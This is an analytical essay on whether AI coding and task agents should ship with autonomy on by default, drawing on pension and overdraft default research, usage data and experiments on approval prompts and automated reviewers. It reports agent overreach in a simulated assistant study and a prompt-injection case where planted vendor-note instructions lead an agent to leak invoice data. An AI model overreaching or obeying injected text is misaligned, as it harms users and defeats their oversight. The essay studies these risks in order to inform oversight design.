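Two of the causes are specific to pensions. Employees who leave early often forfeit the employer's contributions, and people cash out 42% of their balances when they change jobs. The other two could easily apply to software. Employees who had to opt in raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap on their own, and many people declined the automatic increases. Across 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Vanguard reports acceptance of around 60% among its clients, but using its figures instead still left the effects far below the early estimates.

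So part of the loss under opt-in is a delay, because people who want a feature tend to find it eventually. An estimate from the first month will therefore exaggerate the loss. How much they lose still depends on how long they take to find the feature. Auto mode was opt-in on the Team plan for less than five months before Anthropic reversed the default, and a user who would have taken a year to find it went without it for that whole period. Users may also have to start again with each new product, as savers do with each new employer.

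One of the nine firms preset a fairly high contribution rate, 5% of income. The gap in total contributions between the two groups fell from 2.3% of income to 0.6% by the twelfth month, even though more people were still participating under automatic enrolment. Choi and colleagues suspect that the preset led some employees to save less than they would otherwise have chosen to. Similarly, a careful user who would have set up a proper sandbox might accept an agent mode's automated review because it is on by default and seems good enough.

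This evidence did not persuade Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, that employers should go back to opt-in. Munnell thinks automatic enrolment still helps and does little harm. That is a reasonable defence of a pension default, but people disagree about whether a default-on agent does little harm.

### Defaults that don't hold

Willis studied a default that was meant to protect people and largely failed. In 2010, a US rule stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on ATM withdrawals and one-off debit-card purchases unless the customer had agreed to overdraft coverage. A default seemed ideal here because the options were confusing and over 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee.

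Yet a few months later, one large bank reported that 53% of its customers who overdrew ten or more times a year had signed up for coverage, compared with 21% of those who overdrew fewer than four times. The people the rule was mainly for were the most likely to give up its protection. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new accounts for coverage.

The banks got customers to sign up for overdraft coverage mostly within the rules. They stationed staff at cash machines and phoned customers who overdrew often. Some made online customers respond to a screen before they could reach their accounts. New customers had to tick a box either way, so keeping the protective default took as much effort as giving it up. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

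Willis concludes that a protective default will fail when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. A vendor that chooses manual approval for its own reasons doesn't oppose that default, so the comparison with the banks is imperfect. But if a law required agents to ship with autonomy off, all four conditions would hold for a vendor that earns more from long unattended runs. That vendor would also have better access to its users than any bank, since it designs the screen they work on. Willis thinks such defaults need substantive regulation behind them.

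Manual approval may be slippery even when nobody wants it to be, because users who leave it to stop the prompts make the same trade as the banks' customers. The users who get the most prompts have the strongest reason to leave, and they also run the most actions. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) calls a related problem uninformed opt-out. When a choice is hard to understand, people may leave the default without working it out, so a confusing setting isn't necessarily a sticky one. A programmer who switches to bypass mode out of annoyance fits this description.

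### Automatic model selection in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran something close to an experiment on defaults in ChatGPT in August 2025. Until then, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to pick one from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a system that automatically chooses whether to answer quickly or reason for longer.

On 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted figures on the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. The share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Willison (2025) reproduced the figures as evidence of how few people had used the old menu to upgrade. If the automatic choice gave reasoning models to roughly the right users, more than six in seven of the free users who needed one had not been using one before.

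That condition is far from certain, and the change wasn't a controlled test. LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning* (2025) quotes another of Altman's posts from the same day, which announced higher reasoning limits for Plus users. Those limits may explain some of the increase in Plus users' use of reasoning models. OpenAI had also withdrawn the older models from most users, so they couldn't go back to them. And the figures count people who used a reasoning model, whether or not they got a better answer.

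Users objected loudly to losing the choice of model. By 8 August, according to 9to5Mac (2025), OpenAI had said it would show which kind of model was answering, let people choose again, and restore an older model, GPT-4o, for Plus subscribers. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* describes the resulting menu, which offered "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and turned what had been a replacement into a default that people could change.

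This is the closest case to an agent feature, and it supports the critics, at least on uptake. But the stakes were low, because if ChatGPT picks the wrong model, the user gets a slow or mediocre answer and can ask again.

### More users and more benefit

All these studies measure how many people end up with an option or how much they save. Even in pensions, neither is the same as how much better off people are. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that extra unsecured debt offsets about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment creates.

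An invented example shows that the same increase in uptake of an agent feature can help or harm users overall. Suppose that turning the feature on by default brings in 700 more users. In a given month, 650 of them save two hours each, and the other 50 lose 20 hours each to a bad action by the agent. Together they save 1,300 hours and lose 1,000, a net gain of 300 hours. If bad actions affect 70 users instead of 50, the group saves 1,260 hours and loses 1,400, a net loss of 140 hours. The change breaks even when bad actions affect about 64 of the 700 users, or one in eleven.

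The break-even share depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If a bad action loses a user 200 hours instead of 20, seven harmed users are enough to cancel the benefit to everyone else.

Choi and colleagues' finding about catching up complicates the example further. Suppose that 300 of the 700 would have switched the feature on themselves within a few months. The default makes no long-run difference to them, so only the other 400 count. If the 50 bad months are spread evenly among all 700, the lasting benefit is about 170 hours a month. If all 50 fall on the 400, 350 users gain 700 hours, 50 lose 1,000, and the default does a net harm of 300 hours a month. This is plausible, because people who don't look for settings may also be less likely to keep backups. But the 400 could instead have fewer of the bad months if the people who seek out autonomy give agents the riskiest jobs.

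According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, whether a nudge works on someone depends on whether that person already wanted the option. This gives some reason to hope that defaults mostly bring in people who will benefit, though an agent's mistakes can still harm people who wanted it to work alone.

### From savings to agents

The retirement studies give good reason to think that an opt-in agent feature will reach fewer people than would keep it if it were on by default. They don't show how many fewer, and they apply better to some features than to others. An employee who does nothing after automatic enrolment still accumulates money, but a feature such as computer use produces nothing until the user thinks of a task for it, so turning it on for everybody may achieve little. Auto mode is more like automatic enrolment, because it changes what happens during work the user was going to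 do anyway.

Turning agent features on by default also puts some users at risk. They would be better off with manual approval, but inertia will keep many of them from switching to it, just as it kept employees at 2% of pay.

Savings research can't show how much harm an AI agent's default settings could do. An employee whose preset savings rate is too high has less to spend each month and can change the rate. Employers also generally gain when more people join the plan, as Willis observes, so nobody involved has much reason to mislead the saver. Pensions have no counterpart to the database lost before its owner finds the setting, and the break-even calculation depends on how often such losses happen and how bad they are.

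Anthropic may already have relevant data, because auto mode became the default on Team plans about six weeks before it did on Enterprise plans. Enterprise customers differ from small teams in many ways, so simply comparing their losses would be misleading. Anthropic could instead compare how each group's losses changed over those six weeks, and look at how many people stayed in the new mode.

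## Usage data on who turns on advanced AI features

Critics say that opt-in settings favour sophisticated users, who find the settings and gain an advantage over everyone else. If so, experienced users should turn on autonomy more often than beginners and get more done because of it. AI companies have published plenty of data on who uses which features, but it is much harder to establish that a setting explains the difference between the groups, because people who look for settings differ from other people in many ways.

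### Experience and autonomy in Claude Code

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could see only separate tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's API. Privacy rules kept them from reading the transcripts, so a Claude model made any judgements about content, such as a task's complexity.

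Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Auto mode, which provides an automated reviewer, launched a month after the study reporting these figures was published, so most of these users presumably had no reviewer, human or automated.

Anthropic suggests that trust builds steadily with use. It also concedes that some users may never have liked Claude Code's default of asking before each action, and just took time to change it. This is the critics' explanation, and it would produce the same curve. A change in the mix of users would too. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted autonomy from the start, while beginners who disliked the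 tool and left are missing from the later part of the curve.

Among users with 750 sessions, apparently more than half of sessions still involved some manual approval, which counts against the critics. These users have almost certainly noticed that other permission modes exist, so ignorance of the setting can't explain much of the manual approval, though employers' rules may explain some of it.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between a user message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the rise is probably because people who are prompted before every command can reject it there, so they have less need to interrupt. Most interruptions were not obviously about safety.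 The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic argues from its data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so Anthropic infers that earlier models could have worked for longer than they did. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

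This is decent evidence that people could have given agents more autonomy sooner, but weak evidence that the default held them back, since the longest turns nearly doubled while manual approval remained the default. The median turn lasted only 45 seconds, but a turn also ends when the job is finished, so many short turns were probably just short jobs. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That rate gives people little reason to leave an agent unsupervised, and Anthropic warns that the estimate measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs.

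### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares ChatGPT Plus subscribers by how many reasoning tokens they use (tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes). A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI adds that such power users can produce more economically valuable work, but it gives no measurement of that work.

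Some of the sevenfold gap exists because power users sent more messages. They used almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they must also have sent well over twice as many messages. A bigger problem for critics of conservative defaults is that OpenAI chose the Plus plan because everyone on it gets reasoning models and tools automatically. Some subscribers may select the "Thinking" option by hand more often than others, but nobody in the comparison lacks reasoning because they failed to switch it on. If anything, the gap shows how much use can vary even when everyone has the same default.

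In *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI ranks firms each month by output tokens per active user, calling the top tenth "frontier" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical". Frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. A ranking like this will always produce a gap, whatever causes it, and the firms at the top in June need not be the ones that were there in January. Agents also write far more tokens than chatbots do, so a firm can rise sharply in the ranking by moving its engineers from chatbots to agents, without getting 8.3 times the benefit. OpenAI acknowledges that a long response may add little.

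Feature use is a slightly better measure. At frontier firms, 21% of weekly users used plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports a wider gap for subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task. On 29 June 2026, 81% of its power users had used subagents, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. But Cursor assigns users to these bands by token use, and subagents consume tokens, so using them helps make someone a power user.

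None of these figures measures autonomy. A chatbot can reason about a proof for ten minutes without changing anything on the user's computer, while an agent in bypass mode can delete a folder after hardly any reasoning. Someone who meets OpenAI's definition of a power user may still read every approval prompt.

Price and circumstances also differ between the groups. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) uses OpenAI's own records for the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Among people active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. The staff have no usage limits, many colleagues to learn from and regular training. In January, OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting had hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens,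 and within another month about 75%. This rise came during an internal push with training sessions, so people with no engineering background can evidently catch up fast when their employer pays for the tool and teaches them to use it.

### What long-standing users do better

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than other users to have a successful conversation. Because the longer-standing users might have been bringing easier tasks, the researchers also compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the model, country and type of use, the gap was about 4 points.

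Those controls rule out some mundane explanations, but controlling for tasks can't rule out two others. Early adopters may have been more technical to begin with, and people who got poor results may have left before the six months were up. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, without asking the user.

The experienced group iterated with Claude more and were much less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. Anthropic had guessed that sophisticated users would automate more. The 2025 study *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* found a similar pattern with coding agents, based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, who planned the work, supervised it and did not let agents run entirely alone. Agents have improved a lot since then. Still, skipping approval prompts is a separate choice from handing over a job,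 and the Claude Code curve only shows how often users skip prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives clearer evidence on skill. A classifier rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The analysis then looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or committed code. With the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and the subject held constant, novices met that standard in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28 to 33%. The agent also took about 12 actions per message from an expert, compared with five per message from a novice.

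Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. People in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knew exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow counted as an expert, even if they had never used the programming language.

The expertise measure is also somewhat circular, because the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic didn't control for permission mode either, so experts may have gotten more actions per message partly because they had turned off permission prompts. But it is hard to attribute a doubling of the success rate to that setting.

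### Output gains and fewer prompts

If permission prompts slow people down, removing them should raise output. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for merging into the main codebase. Anthropic did not describe the comparison, but auto mode had been opt-in on those plans, so users or their administrators had chosen it. Productive teams may adopt new features sooner, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison group may also have included people who weren't seeing prompts, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in bypass mode at the time.

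A field study at Microsoft has a much better design but addresses a different question. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. To estimate these engineers' output without the tools, the researchers randomly split engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and tracked each group's merged pull requests per day. They used 15 months of earlier data to model how those ten series moved with the adopters' output, then used the model to project the adopters' output forward. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than projected, with a 95% interval of 14.5 to 33.7%.

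When the researchers tested their model with a false rollout date of October 2025, they got a change of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero, as they should have. That is reassuring about the method, but engineers still chose whether to adopt the tool, and someone starting a big project in January might both pick up a new tool and merge more code because of the project. A second analysis, which compared each engineer's weeks with one another, found that output was 15% higher in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50% higher with five or more. Busy coding weeks would produce this pattern even if the tool had no effect, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues call it an association, not a cause. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

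Microsoft's 24% compares having an agent with not having one, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's 25%. The engineers also got that gain while Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Sarkar's work on Cursor may be the closest thing to a study of a changed default. According to LeadDev, companies using Cursor's agent as their default merged 39% more pull requests than companies that did not, based on 24 organisations. That figure also seems to measure the effect of using an agent at all.

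The jump from less to more autonomy looks smaller in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which matched over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers. Commits, or saved changes to code, were 140% above the starting level once developers had interactive agents and 180% above it once they also had autonomous ones. If the starting level is 100, that is a rise from 240 to 280, or about 17%. The total gain in the number of projects was only 50%, so a 25% rise in pull requests could mean much less than 25% more finished software.

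None of these comparisons assigned the tool or the setting at random. Researchers did run field experiments with an earlier coding assistant at three companies. MIT Sloan reports that less-experienced developers there adopted it more and gained more, so a new tool doesn't necessarily favour people who are already good at the job.

### How big an advantage a setting could give

Suppose that skipping approval prompts causes all of Anthropic's 25% gain, and that the gain applies to every session without manual approval. A beginner who works that way in 20% of sessions gains 5% overall, and an experienced user who does so in 40% gains 10%. The setting therefore gives the experienced user an advantage of just under 5% (1.10 / 1.05). Someone who never finds the switch produces 20% less than someone who always uses it, which is a real loss but far smaller than a factor of seven or eight.

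Opt-in defaults could be unfair to some people even if they explain little of the gap between heavy and typical users. Differences in need probably explain more, since most people have few tasks that need an agent to run for an hour. Price also matters. Auto mode's classifier uses extra tokens on every tool call, and Anthropic charged Claude Code users for them until 7 August 2026, so some people may have left the mode off to save money.

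Paying customers also change settings that they can see and care about. In the Economic Index data, Sonnet was the default model in the Claude chatbot, but 51% of usage on paid accounts went to the more expensive Opus. Because this figure measures usage rather than people, a few heavy users could account for much of it. Still, it suggests that inertia is weaker for a visible model menu than for a pension form.

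### Autonomy for beginners

The fairness argument for default-on is strongest for people who would do well with an agent but never open its settings. The Microsoft study offers some evidence that such people exist. Junior engineers had 13 to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level ones, yet among those who used the tools, juniors saw larger gains in merged pull requests. Colleagues' use mattered far more than seniority. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216% higher when over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it than when nobody did. Similar people tend to work together, so not all of that difference is influence. But if people mostly learn about features from colleagues, opt-in will most disadvantage those who work alone or in teams where nobody has tried them. A default reaches them all at once, as when the healthcare company Garner Health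 made auto mode the starting mode for all 550 of its employees.

However, turning agent features on by default gives beginners an autonomous agent before they have learned when to step in. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing anything 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. They reached a verified success in 4% of these sessions, compared with 15% for experts. When an agent runs longer before stopping, a novice has more to sort out.

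The rise in interruptions with experience doesn't show that beginners can't interrupt well. Beginners were mostly getting prompts, so they had less reason to interrupt. Nor does it show that experienced users learned anything from approving commands, since they may have learned from seeing a few hundred results instead. Users who interrupt often also aren't necessarily careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

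The disagreement is partly about what "beginner" means. The accountant with the reconciliation script is new to the tool but knows what a right answer looks like, and would probably benefit from having agent features on by default. Someone who knows neither the tool nor the subject can't tell when the agent has gone wrong, and gains little from extra speed. A vendor can't tell these two kinds of user apart by counting sessions. Even the accountant may not recognise a command that wipes a folder, and the success rates wouldn't show the damage, because they measure only whether people got what they wanted.

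The choice of reviewer therefore matters. Turning on bypass mode by default would be reckless for beginners. Automated review would be safer, but it can't do everything an experienced user does. A classifier that looks for destructive actions won't stop an agent from spending an hour carefully building the wrong thing, and people most often interrupt to supply missing context.

### Data that would separate defaults from skill

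The cleanest test would be for a vendor to randomly assign half of its new users to start in manual approval and half in auto mode, and let everyone switch. Suppose that after three months, 80% of those who started in auto mode are using it, compared with 30% of those who started in manual approval, and that the auto-mode starters have produced 5% more. The default would then have changed the mode of half the users, and their average gain would be about 10%, assuming that the starting mode affects output only through the mode people end up in. The argument is about these users, since the rest would have chosen the same mode either way. If the vendor also recorded losses and rated each user's grasp of the subject at the start, it could see whether the novices among these users gained more than they lost.

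Randomising a default would also avoid a problem in recent experiments, because nobody would have to give up a feature. When METR (2026) randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks where AI wasn't allowed, and one finished none of them. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a poor measure of AI's effect on those developers. Time would still be hard to measure in a trial of defaults, because people do other work while an agent runs, so it would be better to count finished changes that are still in place after a month or two.

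Anthropic's logs may already contain some of the answer. The company stopped charging for the classifier a week before it changed the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. A rise in the use of auto mode during that week would suggest that price had deterred some users, though the announcement would also have prompted some people to try it. Enterprise users got the new default with a software update, version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Colleagues at one company who updated on different days would therefore have had different defaults for a while, and comparing them would control for many of the differences between firms.

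The best test would be to replot the experience curve for people who signed up after the switch. If beginners stay in auto mode from their first session and do as well as experienced users, the 20% figure mostly reflected the old default. If many of them switch to manual approval and then gradually return to auto mode over several hundred sessions, people do extend trust gradually, and the old default was roughly where they wanted to start. It would also help to know how many earlier users opened the mode menu and changed nothing, since they declined autonomy, while the critics' complaint is about people who never knew they had the choice.

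## Experiments on whether people stop harmful actions when asked

Usage data show who turns approval prompts off, but not which harmful actions those people would have stopped if prompted. Two experiments tested this in 2026 and got very different results. People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in one and 59.6% of unauthorised actions in the other. Research on older kinds of prompt suggests how both results could be true.

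### Browser warnings and app permissions

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what Chrome and Firefox users did at about 25 million security warnings. Each warning let the user turn back or click through to the site. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's, and clicked through phishing warnings at similar rates. Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, were less effective, with users clicking through 33% of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

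Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations for this difference. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but they doubted this mattered much, because 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Firefox's warning looked more alarming and included a picture of a policeman. Chrome did not let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out warnings that people might have been especially likely to heed. This omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The two browsers may also have attracted different people.

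The remaining explanation is that Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. They click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although their behavior is the same. Allow rules can distort approval rates for agents in the same way, because they remove prompts the user would have approved anyway.

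People also seemed to pay less attention to warnings they saw often. The most common certificate error in Chrome had the highest click-through rate, 82%, and people dismissed it fastest. About half of those who clicked through did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer expired-certificate error. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue, but people may have learned that the common error was usually harmless. Badly configured sites cause many false certificate warnings, whereas nearly all the malware warnings were correct. Approval prompts are more like the certificate warnings in how often they are false alarms.

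Better design can make people more likely to heed a warning. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

Phone users paid even less attention to permissions than browser users paid to warnings. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users that year and watched 25 others install apps. About 17% of each group looked at the list. Only 3% of survey respondents could correctly answer three questions about what permissions meant, and 42% of the observed group didn't know the list existed. Another ten people in that group knew about it but ignored it, and three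 of those said they used to read it.

A later field experiment tracked this kind of habituation, the gradual loss of response to something repeated. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and said they might otherwise lose course credit. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those who saw changing designs.

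The students saw only about five warnings a day, knew exactly what to look for and had a reason to care, yet many still stopped responding. Limiting an agent to a few prompts a day may therefore slow approval fatigue without preventing it.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

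The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Either way, fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six. The testers may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, where Claude Code users approve 97% of them.

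Anthropic also compared the two reviewers command by command. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, which weakens the case for manual approval as a second safeguard. Six commands are too few to conclude much from the difference between those rates. Still, Willison was right to stress that the classifier let 11% of the commands through, and these testers would have stopped few of them.

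The testers were not guarding their own files, and research on browser warnings gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In a laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of all participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. If having their own files at risk reduced the testers' careless approvals by the same proportion, their catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 41%. This is a crude adjustment based on a small study of browser warnings, but it suggests that the lack of personal risk doesn't fully explain the low catch rate. The testers also had the advantage of knowing that someone was evaluating them and of seeing commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

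Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it built both the agent and the classifier. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier built to block destructive actions may handle better than the ambiguous requests of ordinary work. The published comparison doesn't include false blocks, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. But the classifier led by 75 points, so it would probably still be ahead after correcting for a good deal of bias.

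### Supervising an assistant that does too much

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in a short, plain sentence.

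Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for or authorised. For example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, to read the user's private messages and to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. Some participants approved or denied every action. For others, a Claude model had already decided which actions to allow and which to pass to the user. The rest wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside those four categories ran automatically.

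| | User approves every action | Model passes some actions to the user | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who had to approve each action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and blocked about 60% of the overreach. They evidently read the prompts, spending about eight seconds on each.

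The model passed all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven necessary ones to the user, and people approved 46% of the overreach it had flagged. It never blocked anything itself, so the 53.9% isn't a catch rate for automated review. Blocking those ten actions instead of asking would have stopped all the overreach, but also the user's ride to the airport and the deletion of a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary. The results show that people can approve overreach even after a correct warning, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would do on other days, because it made only one decision per action.

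Users' own rules did worst, mainly because users mostly chose not to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent most of the overreach back to users as prompts, and users approved two-thirds of it. Users had manually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

It's unclear why these participants approved so much more than the others. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so they weren't answering quite the same questions. But they had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Writing rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered, although the experiment didn't test this. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how well a permission system protects them.

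Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited 19 more solely for the rules condition, which had too few. Excluding those 19 slightly widened the rules condition's deficit against approving every action, from 20 percentage points to 25. The late recruits don't affect the comparison between the other two conditions (59.6% and 53.9%), because everyone in those was randomly assigned. The rules condition's deficit against model-assisted review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several differences at once.

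A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. Some people who bought the $12 travel insurance may have been glad of the suggestion, and the assistant asked before buying it. Participants had said beforehand which kinds of action they would never want. In the rules condition, the assistant made 56 requests to overreach in ways participants had ruled out, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference would matter a great deal to a critic of paternalism.

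Yan suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown for actions that can be undone, so that the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would save effort, but users who weren't paying attention would be counted as having approved the action.

### What a prompt shows and when it appears

A prompt can also fail because it leaves out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so even a careful user has no reason to refuse.

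Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each used by 20 unpaid volunteers. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in a sentence above the buttons, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

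| Approval screen | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, not just made them more suspicious. People refused harmful requests 31 percentage points more often with the best screen than with the simplest, but refused harmless ones only 6 points more often. Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline. When the harm depended on a chain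 of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

Compared with the short description, the statement of combined effect added about 17 seconds to the median decision, or 28 cents of a person's time at $60 an hour. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful. The extra reading is then worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost more than about $900, even before counting the additional false blocks. Detailed prompts therefore make sense for a few actions that could cause expensive harm, but not for every shell command.

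People would probably catch a smaller share of harmful actions in ordinary use, because half the requests in the study were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. The exact size of the improvement is doubtful, because the volunteers came from social media and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

Commercial agents mostly use prompts at the uninformative end of this range. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 31 of 290 incident reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

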